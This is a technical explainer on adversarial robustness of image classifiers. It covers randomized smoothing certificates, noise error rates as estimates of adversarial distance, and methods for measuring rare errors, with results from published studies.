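Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise to build a classifier with a guaranteed adversarial distance. Their smoothed classifier runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within

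σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the input. When the answer is correct, p is 1 − μ, so this radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the linear estimate. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for smoothed classifiers, but with smaller radii.

The proof is simplest with two classes, A and B. Suppose the base classifier outputs A on a share p of the noisy copies of an image x. When we shift the image by δ, the smoothed classifier still outputs A if the base classifier outputs A on more than half of the shifted image's noisy copies. Since we know only p about the base classifier, we need to find the classifier with this p that outputs A on the smallest share of those shifted copies.

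Any point z could be a noisy copy of either image. The ratio of its probability density around the shifted image to its density around the original is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the shift. The least favourable classifier can answer B on only a share 1 − p of the original image's copies. It does the most damage by using this allowance where the ratio is highest, because those points are rare around the original image and common around the shifted one. They are the points farthest along δ, and together they fill a half-space. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

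The half-space begins at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the image closer by ‖δ‖, so the probability of class A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the theorem. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, class A still receives at least 91% of the noisy copies after a shift of 0.1 and at least 63% after a shift of 0.2, and the guarantee holds only for shifts below about 0.23.

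With more than two classes, the guaranteed radius can be larger because the errors may be split among several classes. If p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up, the radius is ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). When p_A is 80% and p_B is 5%, the radius is 1.24σ, compared with 0.84σ from the two-class formula.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier, because for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make the smoothed classifier change its answer. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the smoothed classifier gives the same answers as the base classifier, since most noisy copies of an image land on the same side of the boundary as the image itself. The guaranteed radius then equals the adversarial distance.

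Two later papers, which Cohen and colleagues cite, state the theorem more generally. At a fixed noise level, moving an image by some distance changes the linear estimate of its adversarial distance by no more than the distance moved. The true adversarial distance has the same property, because a step of 0.05 can't bring an error more than 0.05 closer. But two quantities can both change slowly and still differ greatly, so the shared property doesn't make the linear estimate accurate for the original classifier.

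### Three distances from one error rate

The table compares three error sets for inputs with 3,072 coordinates. Each set has a noise error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. The spike is the thin cylinder of errors that begins 0.05 from the image.

| Error set | Clean image, original classifier | Median noisy copy, original classifier | Clean image, smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
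| Flat boundary with a spike | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Everything outside a ball | 5.71 | 0.17 | 1.36 |
| Range that theory allows | 0 to 5.71 | at most 0.23 | at least 0.23 |

The linear estimate is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy of the image to the nearest error, and a lower limit on the distance from the clean image to the smoothed classifier's nearest error. It does not bound the distance from the clean image to the original classifier's nearest error, which is the distance that an attack on an ordinary network tests. Both theorems hold with equality for a half-space, so all three distances are the same when the boundary is flat.

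Smoothing can increase or decrease the distance to the nearest error. It raises the adversarial distance from 0.05 to 0.23 by removing the spike, where noisy copies almost never land. With the ball, it lowers the distance from 5.71 to 1.36, because a shift of 1.36 is enough to move half of the noisy copies outside the ball. Proving that a smoothed classifier is robust therefore doesn't prove that the underlying network is robust.

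### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to identify the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, this procedure can't guarantee a radius above about 3.8σ. It took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

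More noise allows stability to be proved within a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of clean images right, and for 49% of images it was both right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, it got 44% right, and for 12% it was both right and provably stable within a radius of 3. The noise at σ = 1 moves a 224-by-224-pixel image a much larger distance, about 388.

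The theorem applies to any base classifier, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still relies on this generality. But in practice the base classifier needs training on noisy images, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out. An ordinary network, trained without heavy noise, often misclassifies noisy copies, which leaves little or no radius to guarantee.

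Higher-resolution images remain recognizable in stronger noise. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and cuts the noise level to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues conclude that σ, and therefore the guaranteed radius, can grow with the resolution.

Smoothing can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give the example of a class occupying a thin band between two parallel flat boundaries. If the band is much narrower than the noise level, most noisy copies of any point inside it fall outside. The smoothed classifier then never returns that class, so its answers for points in the band are stable but wrong.

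### Can ordinary test error limit the distance?

The isoperimetric inequality applies to Gaussian noise because the noise has a known distribution. A similar theorem for clean data would need the distribution of the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a dataset with a known distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*.

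The data are random points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, and a boundary halfway between the spheres would classify every point correctly. An attack designed for this task moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changes.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new points. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

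Their theorem concerns the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, that average can be at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n.

This bound is the linear formula with σ replaced by 1/√n, the typical size of one coordinate on this sphere. For a given error rate, the average distance is largest when the errors form a spherical cap. At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance can't be much more than 0.10.

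To see how close trained networks come to this limit, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three designs and five sizes of training set. The measured distances were always close to the theoretical maximum, both for small networks and for one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The plot leaves out networks too accurate for their error rate to be measured, and these may be farther from the maximum, judging by the first network. If that network's errors formed a single cap at a distance of 0.18, the cap would cover about one point in 40,000, and a test with 10 million points from the inner sphere should have hit it about 250 times. The test found no errors, so the network's errors must have been rarer and more spread out than a cap.

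A simpler network shows how errors can be nearby and still almost impossible to find by sampling. It squares its inputs, so its boundary is a stretched sphere, and it is perfect only if the stretch along each of the 500 axes stays within fixed limits. After training on a million points, it broke these limits on 325 axes. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so these violations mostly averaged out, and 10 million samples from each sphere produced no errors. Its estimated true error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. With unlimited training data, the same network became perfect and had no adversarial examples. The theorem therefore limits the robustness of classifiers that make errors, and adversarial examples are not inevitable on this dataset.

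### Why the data distribution matters

Photographs don't fill a sphere evenly, and even for MNIST digits, test error constrains distance much less than it does on a sphere. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built an artificial error set for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the directions in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. No theorem based on the error rate alone could therefore explain why the real network's errors are about five times closer.

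*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) drops test error and instead assumes that each class is spread widely through the space of possible inputs. One of its results concerns images whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where an even spread over all such images has density 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of the space to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within r of a change of answer, with probability at least

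1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and this probability is already 99.3% at r = 1. But a class of real photographs occupies a tiny part of the space, so its U is enormous.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how small each class is by fitting a box around its images and calculating the box's volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, with 27,648 coordinates, the average result implies a volume of about e to the power −80,000. With a U that large, the formula gives a probability above zero only when r exceeds about 160, and opposite corners of the whole space are 166 apart. The attacks in the study typically made changes that would be between 0.17 and 1.7 long at this image size.

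The volume estimates are rough, because the researchers had to create 30,000 altered versions of a few hundred original photographs per class. A box around so few originals probably understates how much space the class occupies. But the theorem misses the relevant distances by so much that correcting moderate errors in the volume wouldn't close the gap.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked networks trained on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose. They measured the size of an attack by the average squared change per coordinate, which can fall even when the Euclidean distance doesn't. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs fell about thirtyfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The number of coordinates rose 39-fold,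 so the Euclidean distance rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. This fits a boundary at a roughly constant distance, since each coordinate has to change less when there are more of them.

### Newer results for known distributions

Recent theorems still rely on a distribution that researchers can describe exactly. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) derives the existence of adversarial examples in random convolutional networks from an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. Random weights follow a known distribution, unlike trained weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere theorem as a fact about concentration of measure and expresses doubt that it alone explains practical adversarial examples.

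Lange and colleagues assume Gaussian data and ask whether an algorithm can find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They consider classifiers for which a data point lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Kr, for some constant K and every r. A flat boundary satisfies this with a small K, but so do a sphere and many combinations of flat pieces. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one of this kind, and the fraction of data within a chosen distance r of its boundary is at most a constant multiple of Kr.

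The method is too slow to be practical for images. The main term in its running time is n raised to a power of about K²/a², where a is the allowed loss of accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image, with K = 1 and a = 0.1, this is roughly 3,072 to the power 100, before counting additional logarithmic factors. Lange and colleagues describe another method, announced in 2026, that works for any data distribution and repairs an existing classifier, but it reduces the guaranteed radius by a factor of √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

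## Does training lower the noise error rate and raise the distance together?

If networks followed the linear formula exactly, any training method that doubled the noise level needed for 1% errors would also double the adversarial distance. In the 1% experiment, Gilmer and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training each raised both quantities on average. Gaussian augmentation produced the larger increase in noise level and adversarial training the larger increase in distance, which is why the adversarially trained network departed most from the formula's prediction.

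The formula therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Each method helps most against the kind of error it trains on, but also helps somewhat against the other kind.

### Noise is hard to learn

Networks trained on noisy images still misclassify many new noisy images. Gilmer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15. In the same noise, it classified 99.9% of training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images. A network trained and tested on clean images gets about 95% of test images right. At σ = 0.25, noisy test accuracy fell to 62.2%, while training accuracy was still 99.4%.

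The network can't have memorised the noise, because each training step draws new noise. It learned to recognise the training photographs under almost any noise, but this ability carried over only partly to new photographs. The linear estimate of the distance would be 0.46 if every training image had an error rate of 0.1% at σ = 0.15, and 0.11 if every test image had an error rate of 22.5%. Real error rates vary a lot between images, so these figures only illustrate how much the gap could matter. On ImageNet at σ = 0.8, accuracy was only 65.2% even on noisy training images, and 54.0% on noisy test images.

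Robustness to attacks can also be much lower on test images than on training images. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks trained in different ways. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, was 25 percentage points more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 training images than on test images. For a large vision transformer, the gap was 52 points.

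### Other kinds of damage

Gilmer and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that damages test images with blur, fog, compression and other effects at five levels of severity. Gilmer's team left Gaussian noise out of the averages. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Training | Average | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
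|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training and moderate noise training give almost the same average accuracy, well above that of the ordinary network. Noise training does better than adversarial training on other kinds of noise but worse on every kind of blur. Both do badly in fog and at low contrast, and heavy noise training loses so much there that its average falls below the ordinary network's. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy is 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with moderate noise training, compared with 10% for guessing.

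Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one averages the errors. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also used the benchmark's relative score, which divides a network's errors on each kind of damage by those of an ordinary network. The ordinary network scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The network trained with moderate noise scored 98, and the adversarially trained network scored 108. The ordinary network makes few errors in fog, so an increase from 10% to 27% weighs heavily in this score.

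Even tolerance of Gaussian noise can be fragile. An ImageNet network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's heaviest Gaussian noise. It classified only 10% correctly when the same noisy images were JPEG-compressed, although the two versions look almost identical to people.

Recent work finds similar drawbacks and limits. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as few as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images greatly improves results on noisy test images, but that noise at σ = 0.5 starts to harm results on clean ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on noisy ImageNet images improved results on noise but hardly at all on blur, and that the reverse held for blurred images. In the 2019 results,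 by contrast, moderate noise training raised accuracy on glass blur, the distortion of frosted glass, from 51.1% to 79.6%. The transformers were fine-tuned on only 10,000 images, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

Yin and colleagues explained the losses through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail should therefore improve in noise but rely more on the low frequencies, which fog distorts.

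To test this, they added single wave patterns, each scaled to a length of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of robust training greatly reduced the sensitivity to high frequencies and slightly increased it at the lowest. They also added Gaussian noise, filtered to a narrow band of low frequencies and scaled to a length of 8. On these images, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either robustly trained network.

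This explanation clearly fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have prepared it for fog, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little of their content, but not low ones.

The frequency of the perturbations also can't explain why adversarial training raises distance more than noise tolerance. Yin and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations shift toward low frequencies after adversarial training, but for a flat boundary, the linear formula holds whether the nearest error lies in a low-frequency or a high-frequency direction.

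### The MNIST exception

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand adversarial changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. It became robust to those changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found that it handled most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
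| Pepper noise, which blots out random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training raised the error rate in Gaussian noise from 3.1% to 21.8%. If every image had the average error rate, the linear estimate of the distance would fall from 0.56 to 0.23, wrongly suggesting that the training had more than halved the distance.

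The likely cause is thresholding. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black (0) or white (1), so a network can treat every value below 0.5 as black and every value above it as white. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across the threshold, so the rest of the network receives the same input. Earlier work had described this shortcut, and Mądry and colleagues' network appears to use it.

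Gaussian noise has no such limit on each pixel. At σ = 0.3, about 5% of the noise values are large enough to flip a pixel, or around 37 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Thresholding changes each of these pixels completely, from black to white or from white to black. The network's poor result on pepper noise suggests that it classifies digits with such changes poorly.

A linear classifier responds to every change in proportion to its size, but thresholding erases small changes and magnifies large ones. Noise flips almost no pixels at σ = 0.1, about five at σ = 0.2, and 37 at σ = 0.3, so errors can rise much more abruptly than the linear formula allows. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by 8.4, the typical length of noise at σ = 0.3. An ideal threshold erases that change, whichever pixels go up or down, while random noise of the same length still flips 37 pixels.

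This network is robust to limited changes in each pixel, but its Euclidean distance to the nearest error may have grown much less. With a threshold at 0.5, the 20-pixel change that Tramèr and colleagues used to turn a 3 into a 5 needs a Euclidean length of only about 2.2. The exception therefore shows that a defence against one kind of attack can make noise errors worse, but it tests the formula for Euclidean distance less directly.

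### Newer training methods

Later studies mostly agree that adversarial training helps with noise, but their results are more mixed on whether noise helps against attacks. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise inside a network instead of to its input. They recorded how attacks or other image changes altered the output of an early layer in a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. They then injected Gaussian noise into that layer, stronger in the directions that had changed most, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

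When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.16, the network with shaped noise got 35% of images right. With noise of the same total strength spread equally in all directions, it got 9%, and without noise it got none. Against a stronger version of PGD, taking the shape from Gaussian noise in the images gave 69% accuracy for small perturbations and 33% for large ones, compared with 72% and 25% when the shape came from an attack. Shapes taken from most other kinds of damage, such as blur or rotation, gave little or no protection against attacks.

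Part of the gain may come from the injected noise making the attack's gradients less reliable. Adversarial training still did better, reaching 74% against PGD with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, compared with 57% for shaped noise.

*PRBench* covers many more networks. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 and the large vision transformer ViT-L. The noise column uses uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 and includes only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel.

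| Network and training | Clean | In noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 61.7% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, uniform noise | 94.2% | 82.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 83.8% | 96.6% | 46.3% |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 98.5% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ViT-L, uniform noise | 98.0% | 94.6% | 0% |
| ViT-L, adversarial | 87.9% | 98.3% | 43.1% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes a network robust to noise, but that noise training doesn't make it robust to adversarial attacks. The scores of zero under attack seem to contradict the earlier finding that noise training raises the adversarial distance, but the size of the attack can explain them. A change of 8/255 in every pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74. If the boundary is flat and its normal is spread over all the pixels, the nearest error has to be at least about 1.4 away for the attack to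 fail. By the linear formula, that requires an error rate of no more than 1% at σ = 0.6. Noise training could therefore triple a distance of 0.2 to 0.6, and the score would still be zero. The noise in these training runs was also weak, at no more than 8/255 per pixel.

*PRBench* also tested networks in Gaussian noise. The advantage of adversarial training in noise is smaller than it looks in the table, because the column leaves out images that a network gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying accuracy on the remaining images by clean accuracy gives a rough score for all images. At a noise scale of 0.08, a ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise gets about 86% right and the adversarially trained one 81%. At 0.12, the noise-trained network gets about 66% and the adversarially trained one 77%.

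Robustness to random noise can also rise while adversarial robustness falls among networks that all train on attacked images. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) replaced PGD with a search that adds random noise at every step, and gave slightly less weight to the training examples with the highest loss. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained this way kept 80.6% of its correct answers under random perturbations of scale 0.2, compared with 77.0% after ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 32.5% rather than 45.8%.

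Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute this trade-off to the lower weight on extreme examples, but their comparison suggests that the new search causes it. With the search alone, accuracy under PGD fell to 32.2%. When they instead added the weighting to ordinary PGD training, accuracy under attack stayed at 45.8%.

### Noise as a check on defences

Gilmer and colleagues proposed noise as a test for defences that only appear to work. Some defences make the gradients that guide PGD useless without moving the errors farther away. Rounding pixel values, for example, keeps the output constant between rounding steps, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even if an error is close.

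Measuring errors in random noise doesn't require gradients, so a defence can't lower the noise error rate by hiding them. Gilmer and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including rounding, JPEG compression, and random resizing and padding. Anish Athalye and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that these defences hid gradients instead of improving robustness. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a test that takes little compute would have given reason to doubt them before anyone designed a special attack.

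The MNIST network would also have looked suspect on this test, although it did resist small changes in each pixel. If a defence doesn't lower the error rate in noise, that is therefore a good reason to attack it harder, but it doesn't prove that the defence is fake.

A defence can also pass the noise test without being robust to attacks. One method in *PRBench* draws 20 random perturbations of each training image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy in uniform noise from 61.7% to 78.6%. The network's accuracy was 33.5% under a PGD attack but 0% under AutoAttack, which is stronger, so the noise test would have supported a misleading PGD result.

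Defences that add noise when classifying an image are especially hard to judge. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) froze an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and inserted small new components, which they trained on attacked images with noise at σ = 0.1. With noise and a bilateral filter applied to each test image, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 76.1%, close to the clean accuracy of 82.3%.

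Without the noise and filter, the modified network classified only 37.4% of images correctly under attack, less than the original network. Yet random noise at σ = 0.1 hardly affected its accuracy on unattacked images, which was 83.0% with noise and 81.9% without.

The 76.1% figure depends on how well the attack handles randomness. Ye and colleagues found that the gradients for different draws of noise were nearly perpendicular, so an attacker has to average many draws to find a useful direction. Their attacks did this, and as the number of draws grew, the version without the filter lost accuracy, while the filtered version held up better over the range they tested. Even so, noise at σ = 0.1 is far too weak to guarantee this result. Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure could prove stability only up to a distance of about 0.38, while the attack may move the image by 1.74.

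## How is the estimate computed, and how precise is it?

The linear estimate requires only a noise level and the error rate at that level, so computing it is mostly a matter of counting. Gilmer and colleagues fixed the error rate at 1% and looked for the noise level σ that produces it. Their paper doesn't describe the search, but repeated halving works:

1. Choose a low σ at which the network makes almost no errors and a high σ at which it makes many.
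2. Run the network on 1,000 noisy copies at a σ between the two.
3. If it gets more than 10 copies wrong, make this σ the new upper limit. Otherwise, make it the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the limits almost meet, then multiply σ by 2.33.

If the search starts between 0.01 and 1 and each round halves the range on a logarithmic scale, ten rounds bring the limits within 0.5% of each other. This takes 10,000 network runs per image. Using the linear formula to choose the next σ can shorten the search. For example, if the network gets 5% of copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the linear estimate is 0.164, so the next σ to try is 0.164/2.33, or 0.071. If the boundary is flat, this σ is the target value.

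It helps to draw the noise once and rescale it for each σ, because fresh noise makes the error count fluctuate and can send the search in the wrong direction. Pixel values below 0 or above 1 should stay unclipped, since clipping weakens the noise. Gilmer and colleagues set σ to zero for images that the network misclassifies without noise. The search can also fail near some curved boundaries, where the error rate never reaches 1%.

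### Sampling error

With N noisy copies, the measured error rate has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/N). At a true rate of 1% and 1,000 copies, this is 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the rate. The resulting error in the distance depends on how steeply Φ rises at t = −Φ⁻¹(μ). That slope is the height of the bell curve, φ(t), so

standard error of the estimate ≈ σ √(μ(1 − μ)/N) / φ(t).

At an error rate of 1%, t is 2.33 and φ(t) is 0.0267. With 1,000 copies, the standard error is 0.118σ, which is 5% of the estimated distance of 2.33σ. With 10,000 copies, it falls to 1.6% of that distance. The same percentages apply when one fixes the error rate and searches for σ.

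If 10 of 1,000 copies are errors at σ = 0.1, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. These rates correspond to distances of 0.26 and 0.21, so an almost fourfold range in the error rate changes the estimated distance by only about a quarter.

The table shows how many copies are needed to reduce the standard error to 1%, first for the distance and then for the error rate.

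| Noise error rate | Copies needed for the distance | Copies needed for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 26,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 92,000 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 460,000 | 100 million |
| One in a million | 18 million | 10 billion |

For a given number of noisy copies, the distance estimate is most precise when the error rate is about 6%. Targeting 1% instead takes 1.6 times as many copies for the same precision, but it uses fainter noise, which tests the boundary closer to the image.

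These figures cover only random sampling error. In the image slices that Gilmer and colleagues published, the estimate and the attack's distance often differed by 20% or more, so using far more than a few thousand noisy copies makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true distance.

### No errors in 1,000 copies

If the network gets every copy right, the measured error rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite distance. But a true error rate of 0.3% would produce no errors in 1,000 copies about 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below 0.3%, which puts the linear estimate above 2.75σ. With 10,000 clean copies, the rate is below 0.03% and the estimate is above 3.43σ, at the same confidence. These distances are lower limits only on the linear estimate, and the nearest error could be closer.

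If no errors appear, it is usually best to raise σ until they do. But sometimes the error rate at a particular low noise level matters, because a real camera produces that noise or because one wants to check for curvature at several levels.

### Measuring very rare errors

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting to estimate very low error rates. The method replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It scores each noisy copy by subtracting the network's output for the right class from its highest output for any wrong class. A copy is an error if its score is zero or more.

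The method draws perhaps 10,000 copies, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and uses the lowest score among them as a cut-off. It duplicates the kept copies until there are 10,000 again, then moves each one at random, rejecting any move that takes its score below the cut-off. It then raises the cut-off so that only 10% of the new set passes, and repeats the process until the cut-off reaches zero. If this takes six rounds, the error rate is about one in a million.

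Webb and colleagues tested the method with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. One test used a small network that predicts car collisions. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172 even with ten billion samples, while splitting found them all, typically in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. On a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour.

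The method is worthwhile only for rare errors. In the collision test, each of the 10,000 samples moved 1,000 times per round, so each round took ten million network runs. Plain counting takes far less computation when the error rate is 1%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes ten million runs by plain sampling and about 100,000 by splitting. The second figure assumes only about one run per sample in each round. Their version of splitting learns from labelled examples which samples lie close to errors, instead of using a hand-designed score. On MNIST, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional version with tuned settings, but it needs known errors to learn from.

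Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, used splitting to answer a simpler question, whether the error rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of one in a million at σ = 0.1, this is the same as asking whether the linear estimate exceeds 0.475.

An attack can also guide the sampling, as in Tit and Furon's method. The simplest version centres the noise on the nearest error instead of the clean image, then weights each sample to correct for the shift. With a flat boundary and an error rate of one in a million, this would need about 540 samples to measure the rate to within 10%, compared with 100 million for ordinary sampling around the clean image. But the attack must first find the nearest error, which already gives the adversarial distance. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on the attack and can't handle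 images as large as ImageNet's.

A rough error rate is enough for the linear estimate of distance. If the true rate is one in 100,000, measuring it wrong by a factor of two changes the estimated distance by only about 4%.

### More than two classes

A ten-class linear classifier has nine flat boundaries around each image, one for each wrong class. Suppose they are all 0.3 away and at right angles to one another. At σ = 0.1, noise crosses a given boundary with probability Φ(−3), or 0.135%, and crosses at least one with probability 1.21%. From this error rate, the formula estimates a distance of 0.225, which is 25% too small even though the boundaries are flat.

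For linear classifiers, this error can only make the estimate too low, and only by a limited amount. With ten classes, the total error rate is between one and nine times the rate for the nearest boundary alone. If the total is 1% at σ = 0.1, the true distance is therefore between 0.233, which is the estimate, and 0.306, which is 31% higher. With ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, the upper limit rises to 0.43, or 83% above the estimate.

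Counting errors separately for each wrong class and taking the smallest of the resulting distances mostly removes the problem, but it requires more copies. In the example, 10,000 copies would give about 13 errors per class. The class with the most errors, out of nine, would typically have around 19, so the smallest distance would be about 0.29 instead of 0.30. The correction can also make the estimated distance too large. If two wrong classes have almost the same boundary and split a 1% error rate equally, each class's errors give a distance of 2.58σ when the true distance is 2.33σ.

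Han and colleagues derived the exact error rate for a linear classifier with any number of classes. Let dᵢ be the distance to the boundary with wrong class i, which is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. A noisy copy is classified correctly if it stays on the right side of all k boundaries, so

1 − μ = Φ_R(d₁/σ, d₂/σ, …, d_k/σ).

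Φ_R is the probability that k standard normal variables all stay below the listed values. R contains their correlations, which are the cosines of the angles between the boundaries' normals. With two classes, the formula reduces to μ = Φ(−d/σ). If all the boundaries are at right angles to each other, Φ_R becomes an ordinary product, and the example above gives Φ(3)⁹, or 98.79% correct.

Han and colleagues found that the boundaries in real networks are far from perpendicular. Φ_R then has no simple formula, so software has to estimate it by sampling, though for CIFAR-10 it samples in 9 dimensions instead of 3,072. The expression gives the error rate from the nine distances and the angles between the boundaries, but the error rate alone isn't enough to recover the distances.

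The same paper approximates the share of copies classified correctly as 1/(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ/σ)), which avoids the sampling. As printed, this formula is much too inaccurate for estimating distances. For the nine perpendicular boundaries, it gives an error rate of 31% instead of 1.2%, which would put the boundary only 0.05 away.

### Predicting the error rate from gradients

Han and colleagues' predictions for neural networks put distances based on the network's slope into the exact expression. With gᵢ(x) as the gap between the network's scores for its current answer and for class i, the Taylor estimator uses the slope at the clean image:

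dᵢ = gᵢ(x) / ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖.

The smallest of these distances is the length of DeepFool's first step. The MMSE (minimum mean-squared error) estimator averages the value and slope of gᵢ over noisy copies of the image. This gives the linear function that best fits the network over the region the noise reaches.

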